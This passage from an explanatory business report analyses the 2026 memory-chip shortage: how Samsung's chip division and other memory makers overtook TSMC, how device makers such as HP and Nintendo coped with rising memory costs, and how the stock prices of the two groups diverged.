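The memory makers were also much less short of cash than the module makers. In the spring quarter, the money customers owed Micron for delivered chips rose by $13.7 billion. But its production costs had barely changed, so its operations still brought in $25.4 billion in cash. It had cut its long-term debt from $14 billion to $5.1 billion since the previous August.

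### When Samsung's chip division passed TSMC

In the third quarter of 2025, TSMC was ahead of Samsung's chip division in both revenue and operating profit. TSMC's revenue was about $33.1 billion, based on the growth rate in Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*, and its operating profit was about $16.7 billion. Samsung's chip division had revenue of 33.1 trillion won, or $22 billion to $24 billion depending on the exchange rate, and an operating profit of about $5 billion.

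The gap in revenue had narrowed by the end of the year. Samsung's reported growth of 86% implies that its chip division took in about 43.9 trillion won in the fourth quarter. That is $29.7 billion at 1,480 won to the dollar, compared with $33.7 billion at TSMC. Guidance from Samsung (2026) put the operating profit of the whole company, including phones and appliances, at about 20 trillion won, or $13.5 billion. TSMC's profit was higher even after tax, at about $16.3 billion.

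The division therefore overtook TSMC in the first quarter of 2026, with revenue 54% higher than TSMC's and operating profit 74% higher. The choice of exchange rate does not affect who was ahead, since a dollar would have had to buy more than 2,200 won for TSMC to match the division's revenue, and more than 2,500 won to match its profit. The division could easily have led in an earlier boom too, because memory sales swing so much between booms and slumps.

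SK hynix also made more profit than TSMC in the first quarter. Whether its revenue was higher too depends on the exchange rate. At 1,480 won to the dollar, its revenue was about $400 million lower than TSMC's, but at any rate below about 1,465 it was higher.

### A division compared with a company

TSMC's figures cover the whole company, while the Samsung figures cover only its most profitable part. Samsung as a whole had an operating margin of 42.8% in the first quarter, well below TSMC's 58.1%, because it also sells phones and appliances at much lower margins. The chip division contributed 93.8% of Samsung's operating profit.

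Some of the chip division's customers are other parts of Samsung. The company's chip, display, phone and appliance businesses reported revenues totaling 140.8 trillion won, but Samsung as a whole reported only 133.9 trillion, so at least 6.9 trillion won must have been sales between them. The phone business needs both memory and screens, so it isn't clear how much of this went to the chip division. A higher memory price on those sales moves profit from one part of Samsung to another without increasing the company's total profit.

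More importantly, the two businesses sell mostly different things. TSMC is a foundry, a factory that makes chips designed by other companies. Memory made up 91.6% of sales at Samsung's chip division, or 74.8 trillion won. The remaining 6.9 trillion won, about $4.7 billion, came from Samsung's own foundry, which competes directly with TSMC, and a business that designs its own processors and image sensors. Even if all of that had come from the foundry, it would have been only about an eighth of TSMC's revenue.

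Both of Samsung's smaller chip businesses were still losing money, according to the Chosun Daily report that TrendForce cites. Industry estimates put the losses in the trillions of won, though they were smaller than a year earlier. Samsung said only that the foundry's earnings had declined because of a seasonal lull.

These losses mean that memory's margin was higher than the division's 65.7%. If the other businesses had broken even, memory would have earned all 53.7 trillion won of the division's profit on sales of 74.8 trillion, a margin of 72%. If they had lost 1 trillion won, its margin would have been 73%. Samsung's memory business was therefore about as profitable as SK hynix, and the businesses most like TSMC lowered the division's margin.

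### How TSMC's prices differ

A standard DDR5 chip from Samsung does much the same job as one from Micron. When both are scarce, buyers who can't get enough from one maker bid for the other's chips, and makers can ask for higher prices at the next quarterly talks.

TSMC makes each chip to one customer's design. Only Nvidia can use an unfinished Nvidia processor, so there is no spot price for it, and TSMC negotiates prices with each customer. Those prices depend largely on the manufacturing process, and newer processes cost more. TSMC's revenue in dollars rose by 6.4% in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 86% for Samsung.

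Fixed costs are not the main reason for the contrast, because TSMC's are enormous too. In the third quarter of 2026, TSMC spent $13.8 billion on factories and equipment, or 30% of its revenue. Samsung spent 27.2 trillion won on its chip business, or 18% of the division's revenue, based on figures in Báo Mới's *Samsung chi 29 nghìn tỷ won đầu tư quý III* (2026). If TSMC could double its prices in a quarter, most of the increase would also go to profit.

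TSMC's margins have been much steadier than those of Samsung's chip division. TSMC's operating margin was 58.1% in the first quarter, 60.3% in the second and 58.7% in the third, according to the company's first-quarter release and Dünya's *TSMC kârda rekor kırdı*. TSMC attributed the third-quarter fall in its gross margin mainly to the cost of starting production with its new 2-nanometer process. The operating margin of Samsung's chip division rose from 21% in the third quarter of 2025 to almost 66% two quarters later.

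Samsung's lead is less secure for the same reason. If memory prices in the first quarter had been 30% lower, with the same costs and volume, the division's operating profit would have roughly matched TSMC's. If prices had been half as high, its profit would have been $11 billion, roughly half of TSMC's. DRAM prices have fallen by more than half before.

### The lead in the third quarter

Xinhua's *Samsung Electronics posts record Q3 profit, revenue on surging chip demand* (2026) reports that Samsung's chip division made an operating profit of 106.5 trillion won on revenue of 147.1 trillion in the third quarter of 2026. The won had risen by then, and Xinhua's conversion implies a rate of 1,336 won to the dollar, which the table uses for Samsung and SK hynix (2026). The other figures come from Korea JoongAng Daily's *Micron posts record earnings, signals upside for Samsung, SK hynix* (2026)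 and ANI's *TSMC Q3 (July- Sep) profit jumps 68.7% to USD 23.9 billion* (2026).

| Company | Revenue | Operating profit | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung, chip division | $110.1 billion | $79.7 billion | 72.4% |
| SK hynix | $78.3 billion | $62.4 billion | 79.7% |
| Micron (to 3 September) | $54.2 billion | $43.8 billion | 80.7% |
| TSMC | $46.7 billion | $27.4 billion | 58.7% |

Samsung's division now had 2.4 times TSMC's revenue and 2.9 times its operating profit. The stronger won accounts for about a tenth of Samsung's dollar figures, but the gap would be very large at either exchange rate. *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대* (박, 2026) converts TSMC's sales to 62.1 trillion won, which gives almost the same revenue ratio.

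All three big memory makers were ahead of TSMC by then, including Micron, the smallest of them. Micron's quarter lasted 14 weeks instead of the usual 13, which made its growth look faster. Its revenue rose 31% from the spring quarter, but its revenue per week rose only about 21%. Without the extra week, its revenue would still have been about $50 billion, more than TSMC's.

Samsung as a whole still had a lower profit margin than TSMC. It made 107.4 trillion won on revenue of 195.3 trillion, a margin of 55%. Nearly all of that profit came from chips, and the division that makes phones and appliances lost money.

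Memory prices would now have to fall by roughly half, with costs and volume unchanged, for the profit of Samsung's chip division to drop to TSMC's level, assuming memory was still about 92% of the division's sales. In the first quarter, a 30% drop would have been enough.

Micron's margins were nearing the point where higher prices add little to them. Its gross margin, excluding items such as employees' share awards, reached 87% in the quarter to 3 September, and the company expected 86.25% in the next quarter, according to Asianet Newsable's *MU Stock Drops After Hours* (2026). It still expected revenue to rise by 13%, so profit could keep growing.

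The memory makers' fixed costs will also grow. In the nine months to 28 May, Micron spent $19.6 billion on buildings and equipment, nearly three times its depreciation and similar charges. Most of that spending will be added to its costs only as the new factories start operating. Samsung planned to invest 76.8 trillion won in its chip business in 2026. If costs in the example rose from $75 million to $100 million, the factory would merely break even at the original price of $10, unless the new equipment let it sell more chips.

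## What the shortage cost makers of computers, phones and consoles

Much of the memory makers' extra profit came from companies that build computers, phones and game consoles. Fabien Yip, a market analyst at IG International, told Hsu in May 2026 that how badly a device maker suffered depended on memory's share of its costs and on its power to secure supply or raise its own prices. Yip saw a high risk for phone and console businesses and a medium risk for PC makers and hyperscalers.

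### Cost share and pass-through

Pass-through is the part of a cost increase that a maker recovers by raising its prices. The table shows three products that each cost $100 to make before the price of memory tripled.

| Memory in the product before | Extra cost | Cost left with the maker at 50% pass-through | At 90% pass-through |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $10 | $5 | $1 |
| $15 | $30 | $15 | $3 |
| $30 | $60 | $30 | $6 |

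Suppose each product originally sold for $106, at a profit of $6. If the maker passes on 50% of the added cost to customers, only the first product still makes money. If it passes on 90%, the third breaks even, but its price rises by $54, about half the original price, and many customers would stop buying it.

A maker's margin falls even when it passes on the full increase in its costs. If the second product's price rises by the whole $30, the maker still earns $6, but on a price of $136, so its margin drops from 5.7% to 4.4%. A lower margin therefore doesn't prove that a company failed to pass on its costs.

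### How much more HP paid

Karen Parkhill, HP's chief financial officer, said on the company's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) on 24 February that memory and storage had made up 15 to 18% of the cost of a PC's parts. She now expected that share to be about 35% for the fiscal year ending in October.

HP's forecast implied that parts for a PC would cost 26 to 31% more, assuming the prices of parts other than memory and storage didn't change. Suppose a PC's parts had cost $100, including $15 for memory and storage. If the other $85 of parts now made up 65% of the total, the total would be $131, and memory and storage would cost $46, about three times as much as before. If memory and storage had cost $18 to begin with, they would now cost $44, about two and a half times as much, and the total would be $126.

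HP said memory costs had roughly doubled from one quarter to the next and would keep rising. Doubling alone would have raised memory and storage's share of the cost of parts to only 26% to 31%, so the forecast already included a large further increase. The forecast also covered the whole year, including the early months when memory was much cheaper. By the quarter ending in October, the share was close to 40%, according to Alspach (2026), in *HP’s AI PC, Memory, New CEO Updates*. On the same assumptions, memory and storage then cost three to nearly four times as much as at the start, and all the parts together cost about 40% more.

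The other costs also changed. HP was redesigning PCs to use cheaper parts, which raises memory's share of the total even if memory prices don't change, and selling models with less memory, which lowers it. The estimate still fits with conventional DRAM contract prices roughly tripling by the second quarter.

### How much HP recovered

HP's results in late May were surprisingly good. In the three months to April, its PC division sold fewer machines, but the division's revenue rose 13% and its operating profit rose 30%, according to HP's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). HP had raised prices and switched to cheaper components, but it had also used up memory bought earlier at lower prices. Some business customers ordered early to avoid the next price increase, and HP estimated that these orders had added 2 to 3% to revenue. The old stock and the early orders could not help for long, and HP warned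 that its PC margin would reach a low point in the quarter to October.

The table shows the PC division's results, with changes from a year earlier. The October 2025 figures come from HP (2025), and the July 2026 figures come from HP's *Q3 FY2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). For the last quarter, the revenue and unit figures come from ChannelNews' *HP PC Revenue Jumps 14% As Unit Sales Plunge 29%* (2026), and the margin comes from *HP Aktie* (2026), an article on a German investors' site.

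| Three months to | Revenue | PCs sold | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | +8% | +7% | 5.8% |
| January 2026 | +11% | +12% | 5.0% |
| April 2026 | +13% | Down, no figure | 5.2% |
| July 2026 | +18% | –16% | 4.6% |
| October 2026 | +14% | –29% | 3.0% |

HP's revenue per PC rose by about 40% in the July quarter and 60% in the October quarter, partly because it sold a larger share of expensive models. "AI PCs", which have processors designed to run AI models, went from just over 35% of its shipments in the January quarter to nearly 60% in the October quarter. These revenue figures also include services and accessories. When an analyst asked in August how much of the increase came from prices alone, Parkhill declined to say.

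HP must still have passed on or offset most of the extra cost. Suppose a PC sold for $1,000 in late 2025, with $700 of parts and a profit of $58 at HP's margin. A 40% rise in the cost of parts adds $280. If HP had absorbed much more than a fifth of that, it would have made a loss, but it was still profitable in October. The $700 is an assumption, but HP's gross margin of about 20% suggests it is close.

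Higher prices reduced HP's sales, however. The PC division earned about $350 million in the October quarter, 41% less than a year earlier. It sold 29% fewer PCs and earned about 17% less on each, so most of the decline came from lower sales. Sales also fell because many companies had already bought new PCs to run Windows 11, and by November HP considered those replacements mostly finished.

Businesses accepted price increases more readily than households did. HP sold 28% fewer PCs to businesses in the October quarter but took in 23% more money from them. Consumers bought 31% fewer and spent 7% less. Part of the difference comes from workstations and other expensive machines that few households buy.

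HP could raise prices immediately for some customers, but contracts with others delayed increases by a few months. In February, Parkhill expected to recover the entire cost over time. In November, she said that price increases and a richer mix of products "did not fully cover the rapidly rising costs", according to NDTV Profit's *HP Gives Profit Forecast Aiming Tighter Grip On Memory Costs* (2026).

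Refunds of American import tariffs accounted for 15 cents of HP's earnings of 83 cents a share in the October quarter. Reuters' *HP trotz robuster Zahlen mit enttäuschendem Ausblick* (2026) puts the fall in earnings per share at almost 11%, but without the refunds it would have been about 27%.

Excluding the refunds, HP earned about $3.07 a share for the full year, within the $2.90 to $3.10 it forecast in May. So by May, HP had a fairly accurate idea of what the shortage would cost it.

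### Nintendo and the Switch 2

Nintendo announced on 8 May that it would raise the price of the Switch 2, which it had launched in June 2025. The regional prices come mainly from Quartz (2026) and Dawn's *Nintendo to hike price of gaming console Switch 2, warns on profits*.

| Region | Old price | New price | Increase | From |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | ¥49,980 | ¥59,980 | 20% | 25 May |
| United States | $449.99 | $499.99 | 11% | 1 September |
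| Canada | C$629.99 | C$679.99 | 8% | September |
| Europe | €469.99 | €499.99 | 6% | 1 September |

The increase was probably largest in Japan because the console was cheapest there. The old Japanese price was only about $320 at the time.

Nintendo expected extra costs of about ¥100 billion ($638 million) in the year to March 2027. It attributed them to tariffs and rising component prices, "particularly for memory", as quoted in Engadget's *Nintendo is raising Switch 2 prices as chip crisis bites* (2026). Nintendo did not give separate amounts, though some reports attributed the whole sum to memory. Divided among the 16.5 million Switch 2 consoles it expected to sell, the total comes to about ¥6,100 ($39) each, so the extra cost of memory alone must have been lower.

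Even so, $39 is almost 9% of the old American price. Console makers often sell the hardware for little more than it costs to make and earn most of their profit from games and subscriptions, so an increase of that size can turn a small profit into a loss. They can't save money by using less memory, because developers write games for a fixed amount. A console also stays on sale for years, and its maker normally counts on the parts getting cheaper during that time.

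Nintendo's president, Shuntaro Furukawa, said it would be difficult to keep the business viable if the company bore the extra costs for a long time, according to *Nintendo to Raise Switch 2 Price by 10,000 Yen* (2026). He expected the console to remain about as profitable as before at the new prices. That is plausible because the price increases in Japan and the United States were larger than $39, though retailers may keep part of them and the U.S. increase applied for only seven months of the fiscal year.

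Raising the price can still cost Nintendo money later, because people who don't buy the console won't buy games for it. Nintendo forecast that Switch 2 sales would fall 17%, from 19.86 million consoles. Some decline was likely anyway after a record first year, and The Next Web's *Nintendo shares fall 7% as Switch 2 price hike and thin pipeline* (2026) also cites a lack of new games.

Nintendo forecast that net profit would fall 27%, to ¥310 billion, though according to Engadget it expected operating profit to rise slightly. Several reports mentioned memory costs alongside the forecast, but memory is an operating cost, so most of the fall must have come from items outside Nintendo's main business, such as investment gains, or from tax.

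A better measure of the damage is the profit Nintendo could have made otherwise. Adding the ¥100 billion back to its forecast operating profit of ¥370 billion gives ¥470 billion, close to the ¥480 billion analysts had expected on average. The match may be partly a coincidence, because the analysts had probably allowed for some increase in memory costs.

### Sony, Microsoft and Xiaomi

Sony announced in March that it would raise the price of the PlayStation 5 by up to $150, according to *Nintendo hikes Switch 2 prices and expects console sales to decline* (2026). Four months earlier, it had cut the price by $100 for Black Friday. Sony forecast a 13% rise in income for the year even though it expected to sell fewer consoles. The PlayStation 5 came out in 2020, so Sony could sell games to many existing owners, while Nintendo was still building an audience for the Switch 2. Sony also has film,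 music and image sensor businesses.

Microsoft raised prices for its Xbox consoles and Meta for its virtual-reality headsets, Hsu reported. Both companies were also among the hyperscalers whose data centers had made memory scarce, and the shortage cost them far more in those data centers than in consumer devices. Microsoft alone had added about $25 billion to its 2026 investment forecast for more expensive components.

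Xiaomi, the Chinese maker of phones and electric cars, was more exposed because it sells many inexpensive phones. At the early 2026 estimate of $10 per gigabyte for LPDDR5, the 4 GB of memory in a $150 phone costs $40, or 27% of the retail price. The 12 GB in a $1,000 phone costs $120, or 12%. These figures are illustrative, since the cheapest phones use older types of memory and large buyers negotiate their own prices. They also leave out storage, which had become much more expensive too.

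The maker of the $1,000 phone can also raise its price by $80, which is only 8%. Adding just $30 to the $150 phone raises its price by 20%, and its buyers probably have less money to spare. Companies therefore tend to have more trouble passing on higher memory costs when memory is a larger share of a product's cost, which helps explain why Yip considered phones riskier than PCs.

### Samsung's own phones

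Samsung's phone business needs the same memory that made its chip division so profitable. In the first quarter of 2026, Samsung's businesses other than chips earned about 3.5 trillion won. By the third quarter this had fallen to about 0.9 trillion won, and the division that makes phones and appliances was losing money.

When Samsung puts a memory chip in a Galaxy phone, it gives up the chance to sell that chip to a cloud company for several times as much as a year earlier. The chip therefore costs Samsung the market price, even if its accounts were to show a lower one. Supplying the phone business at the old price would not save Samsung money, because the price that one part of the company charges another does not change its total profit.

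Owning a memory maker can still help a phone business in other ways. Samsung can keep its phones supplied while outside customers wait. A loss on phones also does not threaten Samsung, which earned over 100 trillion won from chips in the same quarter, whereas Xiaomi has no such income.

### Less memory, fewer cheap models and larger stocks

Device makers changed what they sold as well as raising prices. HP introduced PCs with less memory and steered customers towards the models it had parts for. It also put selling more profitable machines ahead of market share in cheap ones. Gartner, a research firm, expected laptops under $500 to become financially unviable within two years. Cheap laptops had the same problem as cheap phones, and the standard DDR5 module made 8 GB models harder to build.

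The shortage also delayed new products. Valve, the American games company, postponed its Steam Machine, a gaming PC planned for early 2026.

Some companies had stockpiled memory before the steepest price rises. In November 2025 Lenovo, the Chinese PC maker, said it held about 50% more memory than usual. Stockpiling only delayed the higher costs. HP said in August 2026 that the benefit of its cheaper inventory had mostly ended and that more expensive parts were now reducing its profit.

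HP also signed agreements that covered all the memory it needed for the year. When an analyst asked in February whether these fixed the price as well as the quantity, HP's executives said only that the agreements protected its supply. HP's costs rose so steeply that the agreements can't have fixed prices for much of what it bought.

In August, Parkhill said HP was getting enough supply to meet customer demand. This seems to conflict with the estimate by Adata's chairman that PC and phone brands were getting only about half the memory they wanted. One explanation is that HP needed less memory because it was selling 16% fewer PCs and had cut the memory in some of them. By then the shortage was affecting HP mainly through prices. Smaller companies with less influence over suppliers may have had more trouble getting chips at all.

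### Apple's protection

Apple seemed better protected at first. According to press reports in late 2025, it had long-term DRAM agreements through the first quarter of 2026. It also sells mostly expensive devices, so memory was a smaller share of the price, and its high margins let it absorb more of an increase than HP could.

This protected Apple for a time, but not completely. By mid-February, it was among the companies that had signalled the DRAM shortage would constrain production. The reported agreements ended just before the steep price rises of the second quarter. Reuters reported that Apple, Dell and Lenovo had all raised prices by November, and that higher prices were reducing PC makers' unit sales. Apple's high margins would have let it absorb higher costs for longer, so its price rises suggest that it expected memory to stay expensive.

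### Shipments in 2026

In the spring, IDC and Gartner expected PC shipments to fall 10 to 11% in 2026 and phone shipments 8 to 9%. TrendForce had also lowered its PC forecast, from growth of 1.7% to a decline of 2.6%, a forecast that now looks far too optimistic.

PC sales held up in the first half of the year, partly because people were buying early. HP noticed this among consumers in December and among businesses in the spring. By late May, HP expected the whole market to shrink by a high-teens percentage in the second half. The fall was steeper than that in July to September, when PC shipments were more than 22% lower than a year earlier, according to a Gartner estimate reported by NDTV Profit.

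The spring forecasts for the full year could still be right despite a fall of 22% in one quarter. If shipments were flat in the first half and fell by 22% in the second, the full year would be down about 11%. Early buying also exaggerates the swing, because someone who buys a PC in April to avoid a price rise moves a sale from autumn to spring.

The memory shortage was only one reason PC shipments were expected to fall. IDC forecast a 13.7% drop in the Asia-Pacific region in 2026, to 92 million, according to ChannelNews. It blamed component shortages and higher prices, but also weaker demand after many customers had replaced their PCs in 2025. Processors were becoming more expensive too, though HP expected their cost to rise less than that of memory.

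HP's dealers reported slower sales and growing stocks of unsold machines towards the end of October. According to *HP Aktie*, HP expects the number of PCs sold worldwide to fall again in 2027, by a high single-digit to low double-digit percentage, while the industry's revenue stays about the same. The average PC would then cost roughly 10% more than in 2026.

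## How stock markets separated memory makers from device makers

The shortage had also pushed the share prices of memory makers and device makers far apart by 13 May 2026, when Hsu reported on the gap. Bloomberg's gauge of memory stocks had risen about 120% since the start of the year, while its gauge of consumer electronics stocks had risen 3%.

The figures below are Hsu's, except for Micron's, which comes from The Star's *A worrying trend as chip stocks drag market lower* (2026).

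| Company or gauge | Change in 2026 to mid-May |
|---|---|
| Sandisk | Up more than 500% |
| Kioxia | Up more than 360% |
| Micron | Up 169% |
| Memory stocks | Up about 120% |
| Consumer electronics stocks | Up about 3% |
| Canon | Down 10% |
| Xiaomi | Down 20% |
| Nintendo | Down more than 30% |

Most of the gap came from memory makers' shares rising. Device makers' shares as a group had roughly held their value, and some of the worst performers had other problems too, such as Nintendo's lack of new games.

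Samsung's common stock passed $1 trillion in value on 6 May, reaching 1,500 trillion won, according to Reuters' *Samsung Electronics joins $1 trillion club* (2026). Micron passed $1 trillion on 26 May, up from $110 billion a year earlier. Its shares rose 17.4% that day to $881.60, after the Swiss bank UBS tripled its price target for the stock (the price it expects a share to reach, usually within a year).

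On 12 May, the main index of American chip stocks fell as much as 6.8% before closing down 3%. Investors interviewed by Bloomberg mostly blamed profit-taking after a rally of more than 60% since January. Barry Knapp of Ironsides Macroeconomics saw nothing that would slow the chipmakers' earnings. Micron's record two weeks later suggests that the fall had little to do with memory.

### Pricing power as the dividing line

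Hsu said pricing power separated the winners from the losers. Pricing power is the ability to raise prices without losing so many sales that profit falls. Memory makers had it in May because they could charge far more and still sell every chip they made. Three cases fit this explanation less well.

Hyperscalers paid much more for memory, but they were also the main reason it was scarce. Price caps protected some of them, and rising rents for AI processors let them pass on part of the cost. Memory makers' pricing power therefore depended on hyperscalers' continued spending, which depended on AI earning enough money. If that spending slowed, both groups could suffer at once.

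Samsung makes both memory chips and devices. Its device division lost 0.8 trillion won in the third quarter, according to RTTNews (2026), while its chip division made a record profit. Because the chip division earned so much more, Samsung's shares moved with the memory business. Samsung as a whole therefore fits the explanation, but its share price shows almost nothing about how investors valued its phones.

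Some device makers also raised prices without losing money overall. Nintendo sold 2.67 million Switch 2 consoles from July to September, 41% fewer than a year earlier, according to Infobae's *Las ventas de la Nintendo Switch 2 cayeron 41%* (2026). Yet its operating profit for the six months to September rose 49%, to ¥216.5 billion. About ¥48 billion of that profit was a refund of American tariffs, without which profit would have risen roughly 16%. Nintendo attributed the rest of the increase to games making up a larger share of its revenue. Its digital sales grew 60%.

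Nintendo's results are therefore better evidence of pricing power in games than in consoles. The fall in console sales is hard to interpret because it is measured against the months just after the launch, and the American price rise took effect only in September. HP's results are clearer evidence. The company recovered most of its extra costs but lost so many sales that its PC profit fell.

Pricing power explains fairly well who gained from the shortage, but it is a weaker guide to which shares to buy. A company with a popular brand may be able to charge high prices for decades, but a memory maker can do so only while chips are scarce. The value of its shares therefore depends on how long the shortage lasts.

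### Why a memory maker can look cheap near its peak

Investors often judge a share by its price-to-earnings ratio, which is the share price divided by a year's profit per share. At a ratio of 10, the company would need ten years at that profit to earn as much as the investor paid. On 26 May, Micron traded at 8.42 times the profit analysts expected over the next 12 months, while the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, traded at 22.15 times, according to Nishant and Chauhan.

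Samsung's ratio was even lower, at 5.9, down from 14.4 in October 2025 (Cha, *Samsung hits US$1 trillion valuation, joining TSMC in elite club*). It fell during a huge rally in the shares because analysts' profit forecasts rose even faster.

Suppose a memory maker's shares cost $100 each and it earns $20 a share this year. Its price-to-earnings ratio is 5, which looks very cheap. The table shows two paths its profit could take.

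| | If the boom lasts | If the boom ends |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | $20 | $20 |
| Year 2 | $20 | $10 |
| Year 3 | $20 | $2 |
| Year 4 | $20 | –$2 |
| Year 5 | $20 | $2 |
| Year 6 | $20 | $4 |
| Total | $120 | $36 |
| Average per year | $20 | $6 |
| Price divided by average profit | 5 | 16.7 |

If the boom lasts, the company earns more than the investor paid within six years. If the boom ends, the company earns about a third as much in that time, and the investor has paid nearly 17 times an average year's profit. The price-to-earnings ratio in year 1 is the same in both cases, so investors can't use it to tell whether the boom will last.

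The ratio can mislead in the other direction near the bottom of the cycle. If the boom ends and the shares fall to $50 by year 5, they cost 25 times that year's profit per share and look expensive, even though profit is starting to recover.

Micron's ratio of 8.42 in May gives a rough idea of how much of its coming profit investors expected to last. If they would pay about 22 times earnings for lasting profits, as they did for the average large company, the ratio implies that they expected only about 38% to last. The true figure may have been lower, because the calculation does not separately value the cash Micron would earn during the boom. The low ratio therefore reflected an expected fall in profit rather than neglect of the memory makers, though investors may have expected too small or too large a fall.

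### The bulls and the bears

Timothy Arcuri, the UBS analyst behind the jump in Micron's shares on 26 May, argued that investors should value the company at a more "normal" multiple of its earnings as evidence grew that AI had changed the memory business (Ranasinghe, 2026, *Micron Stock Reached $1Tn Market Cap Briefly After UBS Upgrade*). His new price target of $1,625 was roughly 16 to 18 times the earnings per share that analysts then expected. That multiple was below the S&P 500's but about double what investors were paying for Micron.

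Dave Mazza, chief executive of the fund company Roundhill Investments, said Samsung's trillion-dollar value reflected a judgement that memory's role in AI was "structural, not cyclical". Roundhill had launched a memory fund in April. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron made up 73% of the fund's holdings, according to ETFGI's *Roundhill Investments Launches First-Ever Memory ETF (DRAM)* (2026). InvestmentNews' *Billion-dollar bonanza* reported that the fund attracted $1 billion within ten trading days. Fund companies generally charge a percentage of the money they manage, so Mazza had a direct interest in persuading investors that the boom would last.

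Analysts who were pessimistic about chip stocks gave different reasons. On 12 May, Jonathan Krinsky of the brokerage BTIG warned that the stocks could fall by about 20%, based on how fast they had risen rather than on memory supply. Lee Joo-wan, who had once valued Samsung at just 70,000 won a share, made a more basic argument in November, when the shares cost 183,100 won. According to Choi (2026), in *Samsung, SK hynix tumble as analysts split on chip outlook*, Lee argued that chipmakers were vulnerable to a fall in prices because their profits depended on higher prices rather than higher output. His premise is right, since price rises account for nearly all the growth in memory makers' sales, but it doesn't show when prices will fall or justify a valuation as low as 70,000 won.

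Analysts at big banks turned more cautious in November. Shawn Kim of Morgan Stanley warned of a "2028 profit cliff", and Goldman Sachs cut its forecasts of 2028 operating profit by 26% for Samsung and 23% for SK hynix, according to Global Times' *China's chip rise reshapes ties with South Korea amid competition and interdependence* (2026). Karl Ackerman of BNP Paribas stopped recommending Micron and cut the bank's price target from $1,700 to $775.

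Even after these cuts, most targets remained well above the market price. Morgan Stanley's target for Samsung was 309,000 won, 81% above the share price on 25 November. In early December, 45 of 49 analysts still recommended buying Micron, with an average target of about $1,463, according to *Micron-Aktie* (2026). Brokers earn money when clients trade, and they value their access to company managers, so their recommendations tend to lean towards buying. Bank analysts were also slow to adjust their targets. Ackerman's cut came after Micron's shares had fallen a long way, which makes it weaker as an independent warning.

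### Record profits and falling shares

Samsung's shares peaked in early June, then fell several times on days when the company announced record profits. The table lists the main falls in memory shares over the rest of the year.

| Date | News | Change in share price |
|---|---|---|
| 23 June | Nervousness before Micron's results | Micron –13%; Samsung and SK hynix more than –12% |
| 7 July | Samsung's preliminary second-quarter profit, up 19-fold | Samsung –6.9% |
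| 29 July | SK hynix's record profit, below expectations | SK hynix more than –9% |
| 8 October | Samsung's preliminary third-quarter profit, up almost ninefold | Samsung –2.4% |
| 29 October | Samsung's full third-quarter results | Samsung –4.1% |
| 25 November | Banks' lower forecasts and possible American tariffs | Samsung –9.9%; SK hynix –11.1% |
| 4 December | Reports of weak revenue growth at OpenAI | Samsung –6.1%; SK hynix –6.3%; Micron –4.5% |

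A share price already includes the profit investors expect, so record profit that only matches expectations gives them no new reason to buy. In July, James Thorne of the investment firm Wellington-Altus said that "perfection was already priced in" (Stonor, 2026, *Global AI Stocks Tumble as Samsung Electronics Results Prompt Tech Pullback*). Later that month, *Samsung posts record $62 billion profit* (Kim, 2026) attributed further falls to worries about Korean chipmakers' own investment plans and Chinese competition. The Chinese chipmaker CXMT had just made a strong stock market debut. New fabs and competitors can reduce future profits, which also affect a share's value.

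The October share price falls were larger than changes in expected profit can explain. Samsung's shares fell 23.9% and SK hynix's 31.5% over seven trading days from 6 October, while analysts were raising their forecasts (Lee, 2026, *Samsung, SK hynix sell-off excessive as memory outlook stays strong*). Analysts blamed a lack of buyers and low confidence in the Korean market.

Samsung's full results on 29 October were slightly disappointing in places. The chip division's operating profit of 106.5 trillion won was just below the 107 trillion or more that analysts had expected, and company-wide revenue missed forecasts by about 2.5%, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung's record $80.4B Q3 profit fails to impress investors*. Total operating profit, however, slightly beat expectations. Investors had also hoped for news about share buybacks or dividends, but Samsung postponed that news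 until January.

Samsung's outlook may have mattered more than either. It expected the shortage to last through 2028, but SK hynix had talked of 2030 the day before. Jing Jie Yu of Morningstar called Samsung's view "marginally less bullish", according to Financial Express' *Samsung's AI chip boom* (2026). In the worked example, two more years of $20 profits would add far more to a share's value than beating one quarter's forecast.

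### Both groups by December

Memory makers' shares dropped sharply in November. Micron's shares fell by about 22% over the month and at one point traded below $600, less than half their peak, according to onvista's *Microns Aktie kann wieder auf 1.000 Dollar steigen* (2026). Exame's *Bolha da IA?* (2026) reported that Samsung lost about $81 billion in value on 25 November. Part of that day's fall reversed a rally the day before, when Nvidia reinstated its chief executive, Jensen Huang.

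A recovery began at the end of the month. On 3 December Goldman Sachs upgraded Micron to "buy", arguing that investors had become too worried about a slowdown, according to 세계일보's *7거래일 연속 반등은 무리였나...오픈AI 매출이슈에 5600선 반등 실패*. The upgrade is compatible with Goldman's November cuts because the bank expected DRAM to remain scarce through 2027 and prices to weaken only in 2028.

The rally stopped the next day, after reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue had barely grown in two months and was almost 20% below its internal target (Park, 2026, *KOSPI's 7-day rally derailed by OpenAI revenue concerns*). OpenAI's revenue does not directly affect memory makers' current sales, but it affects how much computing capacity, and therefore memory, AI companies can afford later.

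Samsung closed at 188,800 won on 4 December, about 42% below its June peak, based on the market values in 王 (2026), *三星电子三季度业绩低于预期，股价一度跌超6%*. Micron closed at $727.08, according to *Micron Aktie* (2026). Each company was worth roughly $820 billion, down from the $1 trillion it had reached in May. Micron was still up about 150% for the year, no more than it had gained by 12 May, and anyone who bought its shares on the day it first passed $1 trillion had probably lost money.

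Device makers had not recovered at the memory makers' expense. Phone shipments in China fell 15% in the third quarter, according to IDC figures cited by 王. *Nintendo stock dips after memory chip shortage and lack of recent hits* (Takahashi, 2026) reported that Nintendo had to buy chips at higher prices because its memory contracts had expired. Nintendo's shares slipped only about 0.8% after its November results, even though quarterly revenue and net profit missed forecasts, possibly because investors already expected poor console sales.

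In May, analysts had underestimated how fast Micron's profits would grow. They expected earnings of $90 to $105 a share for the 12 months from late May, but the company later forecast about $38 for the single quarter it will report on 17 December, or $152 at an annual rate. At $727, the shares cost 4.8 times that annual rate. Arcuri had been right to expect much higher profits, but the multiple investors paid for them had fallen instead of becoming more normal.

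## How long the shortage was expected to last

In May 2026, predictions from people in and around the memory industry for the end of the shortage ranged from late 2027 to 2030. The dates are hard to compare because they often refer to different events. Supply starts to improve when new production lines add chips, but it meets demand only when buyers can get everything they order at the going price. Prices usually fall only after that, and they can stay high for years while falling.

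The table shows an imaginary market, with orders measured at the current price.

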